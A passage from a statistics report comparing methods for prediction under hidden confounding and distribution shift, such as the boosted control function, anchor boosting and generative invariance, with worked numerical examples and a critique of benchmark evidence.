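The one-covariate example, with X = Z + V and Y = X + V, shows how step 3 works. Both f and ℓ should have slope 1. Suppose f starts at zero and both regressions are linear. Regressing Y on V gives ℓ a slope of 2, because V also affects Y through X. Subtracting 2V from Y leaves Z, and regressing Z on X gives f a slope of 0.5. The slopes of ℓ and f are 1.5 and 0.75 in the second round and 1.25 and 0.875 in the third, so each round halves the error.

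With a weak instrument, convergence is much slower. If Z contributes only 0.01 to the variance of X, compared with 1 for V, each round removes about 1% of the error, and more than 90% is left after ten rounds. If we stop after a few rounds, the result therefore depends on which function we fit first. The first slope of f is about 0.01 if we start with ℓ, and 1.99, the least-squares slope, if we start with f. Before stopping, it is worth checking that further rounds no longer change the fit.

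### Choosing the rank

The regression in step 1 minimizes

Σ |Xi − MZi|² + μ · rank(M)

where μ is the penalty for each direction in which Z moves X. To see what this does, take the fitted values of an ordinary regression of X on Z and compute their singular values d1, d2, and so on. These measure how far the fitted values spread in each of several orthogonal directions. Dropping direction j raises the squared error by dj² and saves μ, so the best choice keeps exactly those directions for which dj² exceeds μ.

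Weak directions are hard to tell from noise. Suppose there are 10 covariates, 5 exogenous variables and 1,000 observations, and the components of Z and V are independent with variance 1. Even if Z had no effect on X, chance alone would make the largest dj² about 25 to 30, so a penalty of 30 excludes most false directions. But a real direction in which M has singular value s contributes only about 1,000s² to dj², so the same penalty tends to exclude real directions with s below about 0.17.

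Gnecco and colleagues examine this problem in an experiment where M has true rank 5. They vary M's smallest nonzero singular value and repeat each setting 50 times. As that value shrinks, the fifth direction becomes hard to distinguish from noise, and a regression that misses it will wrongly treat it as unmoved.

We can calculate how much damage this does. Let c² be the amount that V contributes to the variance of U along the missed direction. The true BCF makes no use of that direction, so c² remains in its risk. An estimator that misses the direction uses it just as least squares would, and if Z has variance k² at test time, what remains is

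c²(s⁴ + s²k²)/(1 + s²)²

With s = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 0.98c², so the mistake does no harm. With s = 0.17, it is about 2.7c². The weakest directions are the easiest to miss, but missing them matters only when the shift is very strong. The main risk comes from directions just too weak to detect. A larger sample helps, because the detection limit falls in proportion to 1/√n.

Overestimating the rank makes the estimator drop a direction that it could have used to predict U. It also has trouble separating f from ℓ in that direction, because Z barely moves X there and V is almost the same as X. If step 3 assigns part of the true causal effect to ℓ, step 4 does not restore it. Unlike the damage from a missed direction, this loss need not grow with the shift.

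Even with the correct rank, the estimated directions are slightly wrong. R is orthogonal to the columns of the estimated M, so RᵀX still moves with Z by as much as the estimate of M is off. In the two-drug example with 1,000 patients, the combination of doses estimated not to move with Z typically changes by about 0.045 for each unit of Z. The BCF multiplies this combination by one half, which adds about 0.0005k² to the risk. That is 0.05 when k is 10 and 5 when k is 100, compared with a risk of 0.5 for the exact BCF. So, unlike the exact BCF, the estimated BCF does not have constant risk under arbitrarily strong shifts.

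### Predicting under stronger shifts

The main prediction experiment uses 10 covariates, 5 exogenous variables, 1,000 observations and random forests. Gnecco and colleagues vary the rank of M and raise the strength of the shift in Z from 1 to 10, repeating each setting 50 times. They compare the estimated BCF with least squares, the causal function and the theoretical optimum.

A simplified version of this design shows what risk to expect from the exact predictors. Suppose that U has variance 1 and is a linear function of V, that all directions of V matter equally on average, and that every nonzero singular value of M is 1. The causal function then has risk 1. If M has rank r, the BCF can predict the part of U that comes from the 10 − r unmoved directions, so its average risk is r/10. In the table, k is the standard deviation of Z at test time, and the last column requires knowing k.

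| Rank of M | k | Least squares | BCF | Causal function | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (training) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.53 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 1 (training) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 10 | 12.63 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 |

As in the two-drug example, least squares is best without a shift, and the BCF approaches the lowest possible risk as the shift grows. A higher rank makes least squares deteriorate faster. It also reduces the BCF's advantage over the causal function, because fewer directions remain for predicting U. With five exogenous variables, the rank can't exceed 5, so at least half of the directions remain available throughout the experiment.

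Fitted forests will not match these numbers, because they do not extrapolate the way the exact predictors do. As Londschien and colleagues point out, tree ensembles predict constant values outside the training range. That is correct in this experiment, because the true causal function is a decision tree, which is constant beyond its outermost splits. The design therefore satisfies the extrapolation assumption, which nobody can check on real data.

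In the one-covariate example, suppose the causal function is f0(x) = x and an estimator matches it exactly between −2.8 and 2.8, where 95% of the training doses lie, but predicts a constant beyond each end. At k = 10 the estimator's risk is about 66, while the true causal function's risk is 1. Almost all of that error comes from extrapolation rather than confounding.

Flat extrapolation also limits the harm that confounding does to least squares. In this example, least squares adds 0.5x to the causal function. If f0 is known everywhere and only this extra term levels off at the same two points, the risk at k = 10 is about 2.5, compared with 25.25 if the term stays linear. Tree-based least squares is therefore harder to beat under strong shifts than the table suggests, provided the true function levels off.

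### House prices in California

The real-data test uses a standard dataset on 20,640 California block groups, which are small census areas. The outcome is the median house value, Z is latitude and longitude, and the covariates are other characteristics of each area, such as income. Gnecco and colleagues divide the state at the 35th parallel and the 120th meridian and build training and test sets from these regions, so the test locations lie outside the training range. They fit all the functions with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and repeat the analysis 10 times.

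The BCF had a lower test error than least squares on three splits, SW/(N+SE), (N+SW)/SE and N/S. (N, SW and SE are the northern, southwestern and southeastern regions, and the slash separates the two sides of a split.) The two methods had similar errors on the other splits. Ideally, a robust method reduces error under some shifts and adds little under the rest, as the BCF did here.

But the three successes are probably not independent. South of the 35th parallel, only a short stretch of coast around Santa Maria and Lompoc lies west of the 120th meridian. Moving this small area from one side of the split to the other hardly changes the data, so (N+SW)/SE and N/S are almost the same test. The 10 repetitions don't add evidence about geography either, since they all use the same state.

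The data also probably do not meet the BCF's assumptions. Location plausibly affects house prices directly, through the climate, the distance to the ocean and the supply of jobs. The projectability condition permits a direct effect of Z only if it is linear. But prices are high around Los Angeles and San Francisco and lower in much of the Central Valley between them, so they do not rise or fall steadily from south to north. The same objection applies to the first regression, which assumes that average income and the other covariates change linearly with latitude and longitude. Any nonlinear part of that relation ends up in V, which is then no longer independent of Z.

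Adding squares and products of latitude and longitude to Z would allow for curved effects. But each added term can turn an unmoved direction into a moved one, so a dataset with few covariates would soon have no unmoved directions left.

The BCF predicted better on some splits even though its model was almost certainly wrong. This is mildly encouraging for practical use but weak evidence for the theory, because the improvement may have another cause, such as the learning rate, which differed between the methods. The learning rate determines how much each new tree contributes to the fit. With the same number of trees, a lower rate keeps predictions closer to the overall average, which may help in an unfamiliar region whether or not the method corrects for confounding. Using the same learning rates for every method, or tuning each by the same rule, would help separate the two explanations.

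The December 2024 version of the paper compares the BCF on these data only with least squares and a constant prediction. Beating a constant shows only that the covariates contain useful information. Boosted least squares is a more serious competitor, since Abbavaram and colleagues report that boosting handles shifts in hidden confounding on real tabular data better than existing methods designed for distribution shift. Still, we cannot determine from a comparison with least squares alone whether the BCF is better than a simpler robust method. According to its abstract, the 2026 journal version also compares the BCF with robust approaches.

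### Boosted trees with an anchor penalty

Independent tests of the BCF still seem to be missing. The closest large-scale evidence concerns anchor boosting, a tree-based version of anchor regression that Londschien and colleagues developed for their intensive-care data. It never computes V or R. For hospitals or other discrete environments, it fits boosted trees by minimizing the squared error plus

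(γ − 1) Σ ne · (average residual in environment e)²

where ne is the number of observations in environment e. If γ is 1, this is ordinary boosting. Larger values force the average residuals in the different environments closer to zero. The trees have to take this penalty into account twice: when the algorithm chooses how to split the data, and again when it sets the prediction in each final group. An earlier proposal for anchor boosting left out the second adjustment, which turned out to be crucial at large γ, especially for classification.

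The method is fast enough for large datasets. Fitting 1,000 trees to a million observations with 100 covariates takes 30 to 60 seconds on a machine with 32 processor cores. But it has almost no supporting theory. Londschien and colleagues cite only a very preliminary result, that risk stays constant when γ is infinite. Londschien has since combined boosted trees with a version of the anchor loss aimed at rare shifts and applied it to data on New York taxi trips. That paper also notes that its robustness guarantee is for linear models and that nonlinear models require a separate analysis.

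The intensive-care data would be a good test for the BCF. Each prediction task has 100 to 200 covariates and the main analysis trains on six databases, so the BCF has at least 95 unmoved directions. Because Z is categorical here, identification would again depend on a linear control function and overlapping environments. The three databases held out for testing would be a demanding test of the other assumptions, because they differ from the rest in their patients and available measurements as well as their average covariates.

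## How the methods compare, and shifts they do not cover

The right method for a dataset like the intensive-care records depends on how Z affects the covariates and how the test data will differ from the training data.

| Method | Effect of Z on X | Must the data identify f0? | Test data outside the training support? | Interventions covered | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | Additive, any shape | Yes | Yes, if f0 is a straight line there | On X or Z, with at least one that removes the confounding | f0 |
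| HSIC-X | Any | Yes | Only if the form of f0 is known | Same as NILE | f0 |
| HSIC-X-pen | Any | No | No | On Z, within its training values | Most predictive function whose residual is independent of Z |
| Classical control function | Additive, any shape | Yes | Only if the form of f0 is known | Same as NILE | f0 |
| BCF | Additive, known form | No | Yes, if the values of f0 on the support determine it everywhere | On Z, including new values | f0 plus the best prediction of U from the unmoved directions |

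HSIC-X and the control function share NILE's entry for interventions because f0 is optimal whenever one intervention removes the confounding, however one estimates it.

Only HSIC-X-pen and the BCF work when the data do not identify f0. HSIC-X-pen allows Z to affect X in any way, but its guarantee covers only the training values of Z. The BCF can go beyond those values because it assumes that Z has an additive effect of known form on X. Gnecco and colleagues also allow nonlinear effects through known functions of Z, such as squares.

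When both sets of assumptions hold, the two methods can have the same target. In the two-drug example, Z is normal and has positive density everywhere, so both methods have the target 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2.

The methods give different results when Z changes something other than the average of X. Take the earlier example X = ZH + e1 and Y = X + H + e2, and let Z have mean 1 and variance 1. The average of X is zero at every value of Z, so the BCF's first regression finds no effect of Z. Restricted to straight lines, the BCF procedure then returns the least-squares slope of 4/3. If every test patient has Z = −3, that slope has risk 5.1, compared with 2 for the causal slope, which the independence restriction identifies. The sawtooth is the opposite case, since it fails in a third hospital even though its residual is independent of Z in the two training hospitals.

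### When the confounding itself changes

The BCF's guarantee assumes that the joint distribution of U and V does not change, but a new treatment guideline could easily change it. In the two-drug example, sicker patients get more of the first drug, and U equals V1 apart from negligible noise. Suppose that at a new hospital, doses vary as much as before and U still has variance 1, but the covariance of U and V1 is c. If doctors ignore illness when they set the dose, c is 0. If they withhold the drug from the sickest patients, c can fall to −1, which means U = −V1.

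The BCF's residual is U − (V1 − V2)/2, and its risk is 1.5 − c. The table also gives the least-squares risk, with the variance of Z kept at 1.

| Covariance of U and V1 at test time | Least squares | BCF | Causal function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

Both corrections stop reducing the risk at c = 0.5, for the same reason. Each adds φ, the best available prediction of U, to f0. In training, the average of Uφ equals the average of φ². If the average of Uφ shrinks to c times its training value while φ varies as before, the correction changes the risk by (1 − 2c) times the average of φ², which is an increase when c is below 0.5. Someone who expects the link between dose and illness to weaken by more than half should therefore use f0, if the data identify it.

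HSIC-X-pen can handle some changes of this kind because it allows Z to alter how H affects X, but the change must come through a recorded Z and appear in the training data. The impossibility results of Christiansen and colleagues rule out a general guarantee for a new dosing rule that uses H directly. The causal function also does not protect predictions at a hospital that simply takes sicker patients, as the one-covariate example showed.

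### When the outcome influences some covariates

Lactate makes the blood more acidic, so a dataset that includes blood acidity has a covariate that Y influences. Let X1 be the dose and X2 the acidity, with

X1 = Z + V1

Y = f0(X1) + U

X2 = Y + e

where Z, V1, U and the measurement noise e are independent with variance 1. If f0(X1) = X1, then X2 = Z + V1 + U + e. Treating U as a hidden confounder, as before, gives the additive form that the BCF requires. The unmoved direction is X2 − X1 = U + e, and the BCF is (X1 + X2)/2. Its risk is 0.5, half that of the causal function, and it doesn't change when Z shifts.

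More generally, one can rewrite a model with feedback from Y if the solution for X splits into a part that depends only on Z and a part that depends only on the other variables. Christiansen and colleagues give linear feedback from Y to the covariates as one sufficient condition. It is not quite sufficient, because f0 has to be linear too. With f0(X1) = X1², the feedback is still linear, but

X2 = Z² + 2ZV1 + V1² + U + e

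and the product ZV1 cannot be split.

The type of intervention also matters. The rewriting leaves interventions on Z unchanged and turns a shift in X2 into a confounding-preserving intervention. Setting X1 directly is harder to handle because X1 also affects X2 through Y. Christiansen and colleagues classify the rewritten version of this intervention as neither confounding-preserving nor confounding-removing, so their positive results do not apply to it.

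Gnecco and colleagues leave the problem open for nonlinear models. They note that such feedback is common in time series and dynamic systems, and that earlier work has mostly studied it in linear settings.

HSIC-X-pen partly addresses this problem. Its model lets X be any function of Z, the hidden variables and noise, and we can count U among the hidden variables. In the quadratic example, the predictor (X1² + X2)/2 leaves the residual (U − e)/2, which is independent of Z, so the predictor's risk is 0.5 under every shift of Z that stays within the training values. But the guarantee of worst-case optimality does not apply, because X2 contains U under every policy and so no intervention on Z is partially confounding-removing.

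### When Z reaches the outcome by another route

The BCF can handle a direct effect of Z on Y only if the projectability condition holds, and the earlier lactate-meter example violates that condition. If the meter's calibration is unrelated to prescribing policy, that calibration does not change the ranking of the predictors.

The damage can be much greater if calibration and policy are related in training. In the two-drug example, add a second exogenous variable Z2 to Y, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with Z. The regression on X and V now treats the general level of the doses as a clue to the calibration, and the fitted predictor becomes

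1.5·X1 + 0.25·(X1 − X2)

Its training risk is 0.875. If the correlation disappears in the test hospitals and Z has a standard deviation of 10 there, its risk rises to about 26, while the original BCF has a risk of 1.5. If somebody recorded the calibration, this can be fixed by including Z2 in the second regression and leaving it out of the final predictor.

### Evidence from benchmarks

*When Shift Happens* (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that shifts in hidden confounders are common in real tabular data and explain why ordinary training on all covariates does so well. The paper uses eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark, with outcomes such as hospital readmission, income and receipt of food stamps. Its main comparison uses three nested sets of covariates: those conservatively judged to be causes of the outcome, those that are arguably causes, and all of them. The table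 gives average accuracy in percent on data from new environments.

| Method | Causal covariates | Arguably causal covariates | All covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimizes the largest risk over environments) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREX (penalizes differences in risk between environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

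Ordinary boosted trees beat every method designed for distribution shift. These figures average over five random choices of each method's settings, which may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning. Most of the gain between the first and last columns comes from adding covariates that are arguably causes. Adding the rest improves boosted trees by only 0.3 points and makes three of the other four methods slightly worse, so the case for non-causal covariates is weaker than those two columns alone suggest.

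The evidence that hidden confounders cause the shifts is indirect. Abbavaram and colleagues use mutual information to measure how strongly X, Y, X given Y, and Y given X depend on the environment. All four measures differ from zero in every dataset. A shift in a hidden confounder could produce this pattern, but so could other changes. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, which may change how Y is generated. The paper relies on the language model GPT-4o to suggest specific hidden confounders.

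The estimates of how much information Y contains about the environment given X also look wrong. They are about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, but a yes-or-no outcome cannot contain more than one bit. In addition, the information in X plus that in Y given X must equal the information in Y plus that in X given Y, but for food stamps the first sum is 2.23 and the second is 0.16. If the other three estimates are right, the information in Y given X is 0.05 for food stamps and between 0.02 and 0.42 across the eight datasets. The relation between X and Y still appears to shift, but far less than the published figures imply.

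There is also a gap in the paper's proof that prediction under hidden confounding requires relationships specific to each environment. The proof uses two inequalities, one requiring a difference in information to be at least zero and the other requiring an equal difference to be at most zero. Both hold only if the difference is exactly zero, which means the covariates are equally informative about Y whether or not the environment is known. Hidden confounding doesn't imply this in general.

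*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a later paper by Abbavaram and colleagues, argues that boosted trees succeed because boosting implicitly divides the data into environments that are stable under confounding shifts and then predicts well within each one.

### Proxies that help until they break

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* shows more precisely when a non-causal covariate helps. In the notation used here, its main example is

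Y = X1 + H + e1

X2 = H − X1 + e2

with X1, H and the noise terms all independent and standard normal. X2 has no effect on Y, but it is a proxy for H, since X1 + X2 = H + e2. The best predictor from X1 alone is X1, and the best from both covariates is 1.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. We can calculate what happens to these two predictors under different shifts.

| Shift | Risk using X1 only | Risk using X1 and X2 |
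|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| H rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| X2 gains noise with standard deviation 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| X2 reads 4 units too high | 2 | 5.5 |

No fixed choice of covariates is best in every case. If Z never changed X2 in training, the BCF would keep X2, and its predictions would then get worse under the last two shifts.

The paper's method selects which covariates to use in a new environment from the covariate data alone, without outcomes. For example, added noise that raises the variance of X2 from 3 to 19 is easy to detect from those data. The method learns the selection rule from training environments, so some of them must contain shifts that make the proxy unreliable. The simulations for the main example use environments of 100 observations each and 1,000 repetitions, with shifts of up to 4 in the mean of H or in the standard deviation of the added noise. In these simulations,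 the method kept X2 when it improved prediction and dropped it when it made prediction worse. In two real applications, the method also improved on fixed choices of covariates, including causal and invariant ones, although the gains on census income data were small.

Under some shifts, no such rule works. The shifts in the second and fourth rows of the table produce exactly the same distribution of X1 and X2, but using X2 greatly improves prediction in one and worsens it in the other. The paper proves that no summary of the covariates is enough in such cases.

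These results lie outside the theorems for the methods in this report. The theorems concern shifts that come through an observed exogenous variable, whereas TableShift's environments may depend on the hidden confounders. The benchmark comparison also did not include HSIC-X-pen or the BCF. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* cites an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favor ordinary training because their shifts leave the useful non-causal correlations intact. But if most real shifts change the hidden confounders directly, the theorems, though correct, seldom apply.

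### What the data can reveal

Some of the assumptions can be tested. The easiest to check is the one about the rank of M, which determines whether Z moves X in enough directions to identify f0. Gnecco and colleagues cite a result that their rank criterion finds the true rank in large samples if V is standard normal and the weakest real direction is clearly distinguishable from the noise. In smaller samples, the criterion can miss weak directions.

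For an unrestricted curve, the moment restriction needs completeness, not just full rank. Completeness means that no function of X, other than zero, averages to zero at every value of Z. According to *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024), this condition is generally untestable without further restrictions. It always fails with two hospitals and a continuous dose, as the misleading cubic curve showed.

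Overlap between hospitals is easier to check. One can train a classifier to predict the hospital from the covariates, and if it never makes a mistake, the hospitals probably do not overlap. The BCF needs enough overlapping pairs of hospitals for the differences in their average covariates to span every direction in which Z moves the covariates. This check does not test whether the control function is linear, which the categorical case also requires.

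Testing whether the residual is independent of Z can expose a wrong model, but a valid-looking residual does not prove that the instrument is valid. Suppose X = Z + V and

Y = X + 0.5Z + V

so that Z affects Y directly. A slope of 1.5 leaves the residual 0.5V, which is fully independent of Z. Every residual test passes in large samples, although the causal slope is 1. For prediction under shifts in Z this does no harm, because the slope of 1.5 has constant risk. Anyone who uses it to choose a dose will overestimate the drug's effect by half.

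Nonlinear violations are easier to catch. Guo and colleagues test a candidate instrument by finding a function h for which Y − h(X) averages zero at every value of Z, and then checking whether Y − h(X) is independent of Z. In their additive model, a valid instrument passes if completeness holds. Replace the direct effect above with 0.25Z², and let Z and V be standard normal. The function that satisfies the moment restriction is

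h(x) = x + 0.25(x² − 1)

The variance of its residual is 4.125 at Z = −2 and 0.125 at Z = 2, so with enough data the test rejects the instrument.

Guo and colleagues prove that their test can detect all invalid instruments only under additional conditions, and they describe two types of invalid instrument that it cannot detect. A drug effect that varies between patients can also cause the test to reject, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that an instrument is invalid.

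Data from the new hospital allow one more check before any outcomes arrive. Under the BCF's assumptions, RᵀX has the same distribution in every hospital. In the two-drug example, the difference between a patient's two doses should therefore have the same distribution as in training. If it doesn't, something other than Z has shifted.

This check cannot detect the reversed confounding in the example above, because U changes from V1 to −V1 while Z and V stay the same, leaving the covariates unchanged. Detecting the change requires outcome data. The BCF's average squared residual rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and with normal errors, about 20 measured lactate values would almost always be enough to detect the increase.

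### Generative invariance

The new hospital's covariates can also improve the predictions themselves. Generative invariance, which Meixide and Ríos Insua proposed in 2025, uses them to adapt a linear predictor to the new environment instead of guarding against the worst case. It allows the distribution of X to change in any way, as long as the covariance between X and the error U stays the same. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* describes the method and develops a Bayesian version.

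The method uses the averages of the training environments in place of a separate instrument. Because U averages zero in each environment, the average of Y there equals the causal coefficients times the average of X. These equations determine the coefficients if the average covariate vectors span the covariate space. That requires at least as many environments as covariates, so nine hospitals could support at most nine covariates. As the averages approach linear dependence, the original method becomes numerically unstable, while the Bayesian version relies more on its prior. In simulations with several sample sizes and numbers of covariates, the Bayesian version's prediction intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should.

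Once the causal slope and the covariance are known, the prediction for the new environment follows. With one covariate, the slope is

causal slope + Cov(U, X)/Var(X)

where Var(X) comes from the new environment. In the one-covariate example, the causal slope and the covariance are both 1, and Var(X) is 1 + k² when Z has variance k². The slope is therefore 1.25 when k² is 3 and 1.1 when k² is 9. These are the best possible slopes for those distributions, and the method finds them without anyone specifying the shift in advance. But it relies on stable confounding even more directly than the BCF does. If U changes from V to −V while Z keeps its training variance, the method still predicts with a slope of 1.5, and its risk is 2.5 instead of 0.5.
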